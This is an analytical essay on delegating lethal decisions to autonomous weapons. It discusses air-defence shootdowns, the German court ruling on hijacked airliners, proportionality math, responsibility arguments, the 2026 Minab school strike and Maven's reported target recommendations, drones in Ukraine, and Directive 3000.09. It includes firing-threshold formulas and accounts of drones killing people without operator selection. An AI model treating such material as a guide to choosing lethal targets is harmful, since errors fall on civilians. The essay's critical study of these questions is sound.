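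The imagined network records the exact position, type, weapons and occupants of every object in the area, and can calculate where each will go if nobody changes course. It cannot record choices that people have not yet made. For example, a pilot who is still deciding whether to attack has no settled intention for a sensor to detect.

### Four targets and a perfect picture

Shooting down a cruise missile heading for a warship requires very little judgment, because nobody is aboard the missile, it cannot surrender, and the ship's crew may defend itself. But if the wreckage would fall on a town, somebody has to weigh the sailors' lives against those of the people below. Similarly, if ten missiles are coming and the defenders have six interceptors, a perfect forecast might show that one missile will hit a barracks and another a power station, but the defenders would still have to decide which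 to protect.

The second target is a fighter whose pilot may be defecting, as Viktor Belenko did when he flew a Soviet MiG-25 to Japan in 1976. The fighter approaches a ship at low altitude, armed, with its radar and radio off. Either a defector or an attacker might fly like that. If the captain waits, the pilot may turn away or lower the landing gear, but may come close enough to fire. The captain has to decide how much danger the crew should accept for the sake of a pilot who may mean no harm.

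A soldier might drop a rifle and raise both hands while comrades 20 metres away keep shooting. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The network has the exact position of the hands and the rifle, but deciding whether the gesture is clear enough requires interpretation. Soldiers sometimes fake surrender in order to kill, which Article 37 forbids as perfidy.

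A machine can correctly recognize that a soldier has surrendered and still act wrongly. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has full knowledge of the situation. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Better sensors would not have saved the soldiers, because the problem was the aircraft's priorities.

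### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

The fourth target is an airliner that hijackers intend to crash into a city. Germany passed a law on such cases in January 2005, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a smaller incident in Frankfurt in January 2003. An armed man had hijacked a light aircraft, circled over the banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands.

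The Aviation Security Act let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft. Interceptors first had to monitor the aircraft and try to warn and divert it. The minister could then give the order only if the circumstances indicated that somebody meant to use the aircraft to kill people, and if nothing else would stop it. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

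In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power on two grounds. First, the constitution's division of authority did not let the federal government use military weapons to deal with disasters of this kind. Second, the court held that by killing the passengers and crew to save others, the state would treat them as "mere objects" and violate their right to life and their human dignity.

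The court rejected several defences of the law. It said the idea that passengers consent to this risk by boarding was a preposterous fiction. It also refused to regard them as part of the weapon. It held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, so the law could not be defended on the ground that the passengers were doomed anyway. The state must protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

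The judges also doubted that a minister would have the facts. A pilots' association told them that even with interceptors alongside, judgments about the hijackers' aims generally remain speculative to the end. Complete information would answer that objection but not the one about dignity. Suppose the network established that 150 passengers had four minutes to live whatever anyone did, and that shooting the plane down would save 1,000 people on the ground. On the court's reasoning, no law could authorise shooting it down. Someone who decided by counting lives would do so, even if they agreed with the court on every fact.

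The ruling covers only military action outside a state of war, and the court left open how criminal law should treat somebody who gave the order anyway. The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only attackers, who can avoid being shot down by giving up their plan. Critics dispute the court's reasoning. *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes*, a commentary on the decision, discusses how the court made dignity absolute.

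A supporter of delegation can fairly reply that the court's principle gives a rule that is easy to program, which is never to fire on an aircraft with innocent people aboard. With perfect information, software might follow that rule more reliably than a frightened minister. The ruling therefore does not show that a person must decide each case, only that the facts alone cannot settle the decision, because somebody must first choose between protecting each passenger absolutely and saving the greatest number. The premise holds only in the weaker form that the facts settle the decision once people have chosen the rule.

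### Fact and value in the law of attack

The law of war already settles some of these choices. Each of its main tests for an attack, in Articles 48 to 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, requires more than findings of fact.

| Legal test | Finding of fact | Interpretation or weighing of value |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives | Is this person a soldier? What is this building used for? | Does a civilian's act count as taking a direct part in the fighting? Does destroying the building offer a "definite military advantage"? |
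| Presumption in doubt: treat the person as a civilian | How strong is the evidence? | How much doubt should stop an attack? |
| Proportionality: no "excessive" harm to civilians | How many civilians will probably die, and what will the attack achieve? | Are those deaths excessive for that gain? |
| Precautions: verify the target and limit the harm | Which checks, weapons and timings are available? | Which are feasible, and how much risk should attackers accept to spare civilians? |

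Distinction is the most factual of these tests, and a perfect picture would nearly settle it for a soldier in uniform who is still fighting. Civilians are harder to judge because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) describes the Red Cross guidance on when that happens. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. A villager who shoots at armed men may be fighting for the enemy or protecting a family from robbers. Even with a flawless recording of the shot, one could not tell which without understanding what was going on in the village.

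Proportionality depends most on values, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Two commanders may agree that destroying a bridge would kill five civilians and delay an enemy column by six hours, and still disagree about whether five deaths are excessive. A programmer could give the software an exchange rate between lives and hours of delay, but the rate would reflect the values of the programmer or whoever approved it. The problem hardly arises for a missile that would come down in the open sea, where civilians are unlikely to be hit.

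The legal presumption of civilian status is awkward for air defence. Article 50 treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 does much the same for places such as homes and schools. Aboard the Vincennes, the default was the opposite, to assume that an unidentified aircraft was hostile. The two defaults do not formally contradict each other, because Article 49 applies the detailed rules to warfare that may affect civilians on land and otherwise leaves the law of sea and air combat as it was. For sea and air combat, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions". A designer who copied the naval default into a weapon for use in a town would reverse the legal presumption.

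### Hostile intent and the threshold for firing

Under the usual rules of engagement, once a crew has identified members of a force that the authorities have declared hostile, it may attack them. Otherwise it may fire only in response to a hostile act, such as a missile launch, or to hostile intent, which US rules define as the threat of an imminent use of force. The United States was not at war with Iraq when the USS Stark was hit, or with Iran when the Vincennes fired on the airliner, so both captains had to judge intent.

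Intent is partly a forecast. A crew infers it from an aircraft's course, its radar emissions and its response to warnings, and then has to decide what probability justifies a shot. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is about to attack, a the number of people an unopposed attack would kill, and c the number who would die if the crew fired on a harmless aircraft. If the interceptor always works and the attackers' own deaths are left out, firing costs fewer lives on average when

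p > c / (a + c)

Suppose an attack would kill 37 people, as the attack on the USS Stark did. If all lives count equally and the harmless alternative is an airliner carrying 290 people, the crew should be at least 89 percent sure the aircraft is attacking before firing. If the alternative is a lone pilot, about 3 percent is enough. A captain who counts each sailor's life as worth two strangers' lives would fire on the possible airliner at 80 percent. Software can estimate the probability of an attack and count the people at risk, but it cannot measure how much more weight a captain may give the crew's lives.

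Supporters are right that better information shrinks this part of the judgment. If p were always 0 or 1, the threshold would not matter, but p will often lie between the two as long as pilots can change their minds.

### Who answers for the deaths

Sparrow argues that even a machine with good information should not choose whom to kill, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for its choices. The argument has four premises.

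1. A just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits and could neither predict nor control its choice.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really did choose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. He compares it to sending child soldiers into battle. Children can make decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but children do not understand enough to bear the blame.

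The premise about the commander is the easiest to attack. A commander who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for them. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning covers existing weapons that are independent only in that they sometimes go astray. His argument concerns future machines that form and revise their own aims, so it barely applies to a Phalanx gun, which is set to destroy fast, low objects and has no aims of its own. Classifiers that learn from data fall between the two, because their designers cannot predict every label but the classifiers do not form their own aims.

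A senior officer could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow would object that it is unfair to punish people for events outside their control. That objection is somewhat weaker if the officer understood the risk and was free to refuse, but the agreement would not make the weapon more accurate.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that autonomous weapons can be permissible, and their defence does not simply add up lives. They think it matters more morally whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly than whether someone can be held responsible. A weapon could meet that standard even if nobody were to blame for some of its errors, just as nobody may be to blame for a rare fault in a well-tested aircraft engine.

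Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either. People occupied every post in the Patriot units that killed Nathan White, and Central Command disciplined none of them. Sparrow asks whether a pilot who relies on a computer's "friend or foe" symbol can be responsible when the symbol is wrong, and the Patriot crews were in a similar position in 2003. If nobody could fairly be held responsible for such a shot, keeping a person at the console does not provide accountability.

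### Dignity and a considered decision

Asaro, a philosopher of technology, separates whether a machine could make acceptable decisions to kill from whether it should make them. The perfect-information test assumes much of what a machine would need to make acceptable decisions. On whether it should, Asaro argues that nobody should take a human life without an informed and considered human decision in each use of force. He reasons that legal rules are incomplete, that people have to interpret them for situations their drafters did not foresee, and that a person facing death is entitled to have a human do so.

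This standard is also hard for people to meet. Asaro writes that a poorly trained operator who must approve a stream of targets without time to think may be no better than an automaton. Many of the hurried approvals in earlier shootdowns would fail his test, even though a person made them.

Heyns (2017) bases a similar objection on the rights to life and dignity. Human Rights Watch argues that such weapons would reduce people to data points and kill without being able to understand what a human life is worth. Heyns limits the argument to force against people, so it applies fully to attacking a piloted fighter aircraft but gives no reason to stop a gun from destroying a missile.

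Arkin replies that a robot needs only to behave better than the soldiers it replaces. Suppose that human crews would wrongly kill ten people in a campaign and a machine would wrongly kill five. Requiring a human decision would then lead to five more wrongful deaths, and it is hard to see how that respects the dignity of those five people. The philosopher Bradley Strawser made a related argument in 2010, that commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk, but he was defending drones that people fly remotely. He later joined Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in arguing against fully autonomous weapons, on the grounds that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code and that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

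Heller (2023) adds that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. The crew of the Vincennes did neither when they reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Sparrow's later article, *Robots and Respect*, objects that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy fighters. A published response with the same title (2016) says the moral difference between autonomous weapons and those most armies already accept is illusory. For example, a sailor who launches a cruise missile at a headquarters does not consider each person inside.

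The argument from outcomes is strong if its numbers are right, but nobody has published a fair comparison of crews and software on the same encounters. The argument from dignity does not depend on such a comparison, but its defenders have the difficult task of explaining why a considered decision has to come seconds before the shot, when people could have made it the day before with more time and better advice.

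### Judgment exercised in advance

The best reply available to supporters of delegation is that people can make the judgment before an attack. They can calmly specify, with lawyers and maps to consult, which types of target a weapon may engage, in what area, for how long and on how much evidence. When the weapon fires, it carries out their judgment, much as Schmitt and Thurnher argued about commanders. The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), where he responds to both Sparrow and the paper by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. In a shorter version, the Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), he concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us".

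The US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", quoted by the Mitchell Institute (2024), is compatible with this view. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement process rather than focus too narrowly on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that these weapons can improve the ethical use of force if they have suitable design and control measures. The German court also judged in advance when it ruled on airliner hijackings that had not happened.

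*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers two conditions for telling whether a machine is still carrying out human judgment. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and must keep doing so if either changes. The paper's example of a failure is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It was right on its usual pictures, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use, just as a drunk driver's responsibility goes back to the decision to drink.

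Having a person at the trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. A Phalanx gun that an informed captain has set to automatic during a raid could meet both. The Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado had a crew but failed the tracking condition, because the reason for firing was to stop missiles but its criteria responded to a steep descent and a missing reply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet their conditions and still serve bad ends. People can also disagree about whose reasons are relevant.

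The Tornado also shows that people can judge badly in advance, since whoever set those overly broad criteria had plenty of time. Other presets are sensible at first but later stop fitting the situation.

| Limit set beforehand | What people decide when they set it | What can overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the weapon may destroy | A friendly aircraft matches the description |
| Area | Who may be nearby, and where wreckage may fall | An airliner diverts around a storm |
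| Time | How long the reasons for firing will last | A ceasefire starts, or friendly jets return early |
| Threshold | How to weigh mistaken shots against missed attackers | The raid ends and most remaining tracks are harmless |

A short time limit helps a great deal. Suppose that something which would change the commander's mind happens on average once in ten hours, at random. The probability that it happens within t hours is

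P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

where e is about 2.718. For a ten-minute authorisation, P is 1.7 percent. For one that lasts a day, it is 91 percent. If an officer reviews the authorisation every ten minutes, an outdated one stays in force for about five minutes on average, and no individual shot has to wait for approval. This works only if the news reaches the officer. Aboard the Gettysburg, people wrongly believed that all the friendly jets had landed.

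The situation can change in seconds, as when a defecting pilot lowers the landing gear or a soldier raises both hands between one review and the next. Article 57 places duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, so the law recognises judgment made in advance. But it also requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Software can do this in response to signs its developers programmed it to recognise. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* asks whether human certification should replace human control. Certification can establish that a weapon recognises the signs on a list, but the list may omit one that a frightened pilot improvises.

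*Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on systematic killing, objects on moral grounds to rules of this kind. It argues that people should limit how far they turn violence into a system, and cites the organised killing of colonial wars and genocides. Violence that is planned calmly is therefore not necessarily humane. The objection is strong against a standing rule that kills people, but very weak against one that destroys unmanned missiles.

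Preset rules are most reliable when the targets have nobody aboard and the weapon operates in a small area for a short time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that armed forces are now using modern AI in a wider range of operations than they used earlier, more bounded autonomous systems. A ship's gun with a good record would be weak evidence that a weapon searching a province for a week is reliable.

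### Ray Ramos on the sky and the street

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. He writes that the sky is uncluttered and predictable, so objects there are easy to tell apart. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge," whereas soldiers weigh context and intent.

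Ramos begins with a mistake he made in August 2009, when his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He thinks that AI able to flag contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome.

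The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, because a trained person with several agreeing sources judged wrongly. It is better evidence for the argument about responsibility, because Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and no machine could have said that and meant it.

His description of the sky does not fit the record. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were at sea when they mistook an airliner for a fighter and returning jets for missiles, respectively. *Army of None* recounts that on 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing 269 people. The fighter pilot told *The New York Times* in 1996 that he had seen two rows of windows and known the plane was a civilian type, but that this meant nothing to him because such planes could have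 military uses. He had correctly identified the type of aircraft at high altitude, but that did not settle whether to fire.

People made all three of those decisions, so the cases do not show that machines would do worse in the sky, but they undermine Ramos's reason for trusting machines there. A sky with few objects is easier to search than a street, but it may still contain an airliner that resembles a bomber on radar. Whether people may be aboard the target is a better guide than altitude. The Army's current rules for Patriot make roughly this distinction, except that they also require manual control against cruise missiles, which carry no one.

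## Whether the argument carries over from the sky to the ground

Air defence is the most favourable case for delegation. Few kinds of object fly, radar measures their paths directly, and a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to act. Ground attacks rarely have all these features. Even so, the US military used AI to help choose ground targets in Iran in 2026, and drones in Ukraine have reportedly killed people whom no operator had selected.

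### Five differences between air and ground targets

| | Missile or aircraft near a warship | Building, vehicle or person on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of objects | A limited number of types, although some fly alike | Countless types, often half hidden by walls, trees or nets |
| Civilians | Few, mostly aboard airliners and ships | Often next door or in the same kind of vehicle |
| How status is established | Flight path, IFF, flight plans, emissions | What people use a building for, or what they are doing |
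| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a moving vehicle, months for a building |
| Age of the data | Usually seconds | From live video to images several years old |

Status is the hardest of these to establish, because schools and farm trucks do not answer coded challenges. A building can also change from military to civilian use and still look much the same from above.

The age of the data matters more on the ground too. If 1 site in 100 changed its use each year, about 68 entries would be wrong in a list of 1,000 targets that nobody had checked for seven years. Even recent data is unreliable when targets move. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. Tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle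 of about 314 square kilometres. A drone searching that area would have to decide which tanks belonged to the original formation, a decision that the person who approved the attack never made.

People often have more time to judge targets on the ground than in the air. A building stays in place, so planners can check it before an attack, and the argument from speed barely applies. The argument is stronger for a rocket launcher that fires and drives off.

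Some ground targets do resemble those in air defence. Since the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself. A radar's signal is about as measurable as a missile's path, but it does not always reveal whose radar it is. In 2003 an American pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired at it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Earlier Iranian counts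 were higher. The strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

On 11 March, the New York Times reported the preliminary finding of a US military investigation. According to Crust News's summary, CENTCOM fired at coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated them for about a decade.

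An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, and the images they used were seven years old. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning.

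The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that the database did not meet the military's needs and that the DIA had not planned adequately for its replacement. The replacement is now years behind schedule.

Commanders apparently also had a more general warning. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior officers bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two unnamed sources told CNN that the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If this is right, people overrode the warnings even though the system had reported its own weakness, as engineers might want a network to do.

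In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it also rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray.

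The missiles therefore appear to have hit the building they were aimed at. On Endsley's scale, the network located the building correctly but misidentified it.

The UN mission says US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the American accounts stress the outdated entry for a base. Both could be true. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, accepted that the mission's findings were serious but thought it could have said more to make a convincing case. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the reported use of outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

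The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of this. Its investigator submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, but the department had not published them by late October. Cohen's sources say leaders never ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years.

### What part Maven played

Maven is the Pentagon's main AI system for targeting, and Palantir makes the version now in use. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work in Iran at a company conference in March. He said that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a "common operating picture", identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed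 how to attack. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school. CENTCOM declined to comment in March on whether AI had a role. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. They said a fixed military compound would normally be a "deliberate target", which analysts select in advance and military lawyers can examine. Reviewers would look at it again in the last day or two before a strike and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

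Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. According to Crust News, an outlet hostile to the Trump administration, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished inquiry blames flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was not a finding of the inquiry.

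These accounts are compatible. The best-supported part is that people kept a wrong record and failed to correct it. Maven may then have recommended the site because of that record, and a reviewer may have trusted the recommendation. If so, the recommendation added no evidence, just as a relayed copy of a ship's report adds none. But without the inquiry's report, outsiders cannot tell whether the software did more than pass on the old entry, or whether a reviewer would have checked more carefully without the software.

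Lawfare argues that the problem is not whether AI was part of the targeting process, and compares the strike with earlier mistakes, including one in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians. American drones followed a man's car through Kabul for hours before the 2021 strike, and the people watching still mistook him for an attacker, which shows that people can misinterpret even fresh data.

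Some supporters of AI in targeting draw a more hopeful lesson from Minab. Albergotti writes that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented the strike, and that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Software could run such a search on every listed target and send the doubtful ones to a person. This is a strong argument for automation, but only of checks that hold attacks back, like the interlock that might have saved Flight PS752.

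A careful human check was also feasible. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, whereas a ship's crew can't choose when a missile arrives. The compound had also been on file for years. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Minab supports this view to the extent that reviewers repeatedly approved a target from the same outdated record. More reviewers would have helped only if they had checked other sources.

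### How well software recognises ground targets

Software that recognises objects in images learns from labelled examples, such as tanks photographed from above. It can fail when snow, smoke, shadows or netting make a tank look unlike those examples, or when a farm vehicle looks like a tank. The best-known public figures on Maven are now out of date. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

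Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so these figures do not measure the Maven used in Iran, but they show why a single accuracy figure is of little use to a commander. Suppose a quarter of the test images were taken in bad conditions and Maven was correct on 30 percent of those. It would have needed to be correct on 70 percent of the rest to average 60 percent. In a winter campaign with bad conditions three-quarters of the time, the same software would average 40 percent.

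In a more recent account from Ukraine, Matviyuk, of the drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". This is a manufacturer's estimate, given without test conditions, and newer or secret systems may do better. It also covers only missed targets, not false alarms, and a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank may kill a farmer. Because military vehicles may be a small share of the traffic in a town, even a low rate of false alarms could produce many wrong targets.

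Few public records connect recognition software to the results of particular strikes. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes American strikes in Iraq in which Maven's algorithms helped identify targets, according to CENTCOM's chief technology officer. Up to three civilians reportedly died, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. That admission does not by itself show that the software misidentified anything, since a civilian can be standing near a correctly identified rocket launcher.

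### Drones that select their own targets in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main reason for delegation is jamming. Both sides block the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that needs a pilot's approval may never receive it. Faster human decisions would not solve this problem, so jamming is a better argument than speed for delegation on the ground.

The evidence for fully autonomous attacks is thin. In 2021 a UN report described the possible use of such weapons in Libya, where forces had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputed this. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. According to Just Security, the V2U can select and attack targets without an operator, but this capability does not establish how Russia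 has used it in each attack.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which a swarm of ten drones struck a field and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The account of how the drones chose their targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI identified them: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A manufacturer knows how its drones work but also has an interest in advertising them.

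Kokhanovskyy's words suggest that civilians were spared mainly because of the area chosen. If only enemy soldiers are in a field, a drone that attacks every person in it will hit no civilians, even if it recognizes targets poorly. It could still attack a wounded soldier or one trying to surrender. Somebody also has to know that no one else is in the field.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing The New York Times, writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and was steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The essay does not name the analysts, but their evidence about the missing radio link and the chip is more direct than a manufacturer's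 description because they could examine the weapon.

This case is a poor example of misclassification. The drone may have recognised the tanks correctly, or not yet needed to, and crashed because it flew too low. Better recognition would not have saved the three people. A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building, although pilots crash drones too. The more serious decision came earlier, when somebody sent the drone towards tanks of gas in a place where civilians were likely to be, with no way to call it back.

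People can sometimes still select targets despite jamming. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and each drone could then correct its flight path and identify its target even if it lost the signal. This works best against stationary targets, such as parked bombers. If a vehicle drives off after the link fails, the force must either lose the target or let the drone search for it.

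### More precise than artillery or a tired crew

Defenders of autonomous weapons compare them with what armies would otherwise use, and against unguided artillery the case is strong. If half of a gun's shells land within a distance c of the aim point, the chance that one lands within a smaller distance r is roughly

P = 1 − 2^(−(r/c)²)

If half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the vehicle it is aiming at, each shell has about a 0.17 percent chance of landing within 5 metres, and the gun would need about 400 shells for an even chance of landing one that close. Real crews need fewer because they correct their aim and because fragments can disable a vehicle from further away. But a drone that hits on every second attempt still does far less damage to the surrounding houses than the gun does, even if it sometimes picks the wrong vehicle.

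But much of that advantage comes from guidance, which a drone with a human pilot also has. A fair comparison would therefore set an autonomous drone against a piloted one, or against one that a person aims before the link drops. The Tomahawks at Minab were also precise, and because a database entry was wrong, their precision made the strike more deadly to the people inside the building.

The comparison with tired people is harder to dismiss. A soldier who has been fighting for 20 hours, like Ramos in Afghanistan, may misread what is in front of him, and software does not tire. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which cause some terrible accidents but, in his view, far fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers. The analogy is useful but limited, because an enemy may hide under nets or try to look like an ambulance. Albergotti also recognizes the danger that automation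 could increase the number of strikes. If software cut the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 4 to 2 percent but let a force carry out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000, wrong strikes would rise from 40 to 60.

An army could test the defenders' claim much as a navy could replay Aegis recordings, by giving the same recorded scenes to four groups: rested operators, operators at the end of a long shift, operators with AI advice, and software alone. The scenes should include schools beside barracks, civilian lorries that resemble military ones, people surrendering, bad weather, and camouflage new to the software. Independent examiners would have to establish what was in each scene. Each group would need about 1,100 scenes to give the test an 80 percent chance of telling an error rate of 2 percent from one of 4 percent. The test should also include old database entries, because a trial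 using only fresh video would miss the kind of mistake made at Minab.

Results from combat would add valuable evidence, but they are hard to collect. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies without a radio link, nobody may be able to verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. An attack drone usually destroys its own camera and computer on impact, so an army that wants to count the drone's errors would have to send another drone to watch.

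## What military doctrine and law require of human judgment

Directive 3000.09, the US policy that sorts weapons by who selects the target, contains the most detailed public rules for weapons that choose their own targets. It ties delegation mainly to the kind of target, the task, limits of time and place, and test results. Better information can help a weapon pass those tests, but under the directive it does not justify more delegation on its own.

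National policy is important because no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. The United States has also never ratified Additional Protocol I, which sets out the main legal tests for an attack, although it accepts many of the protocol's duties as customary law.

### Human judgment without approval of each shot

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news item, reported that the core of the directive had not changed. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision and also helped write up the aircraft identification experiments, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

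The main requirement is that designers let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people have to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually. An officer who sends a drone to spend 20 minutes searching a particular valley for tanks could meet the requirement without seeing the tank that the drone attacks.

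The text supports this reading. It mentions commanders, who are often away from the console, as well as operators. It also sets up a procedure for approving weapons that engage targets without further operator intervention, which would make no sense if an operator had to approve every shot.

Officials have sometimes described the policy more strictly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that in June 2026 a Defense Department official said a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. That may be true of how American forces have used these weapons so far, but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement for human judgment does not mean there is a human in the loop.

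The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the *Defense Primer*, says the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less human input in the moment than a drone looking for targets in a city.

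### Tests, limits and senior review

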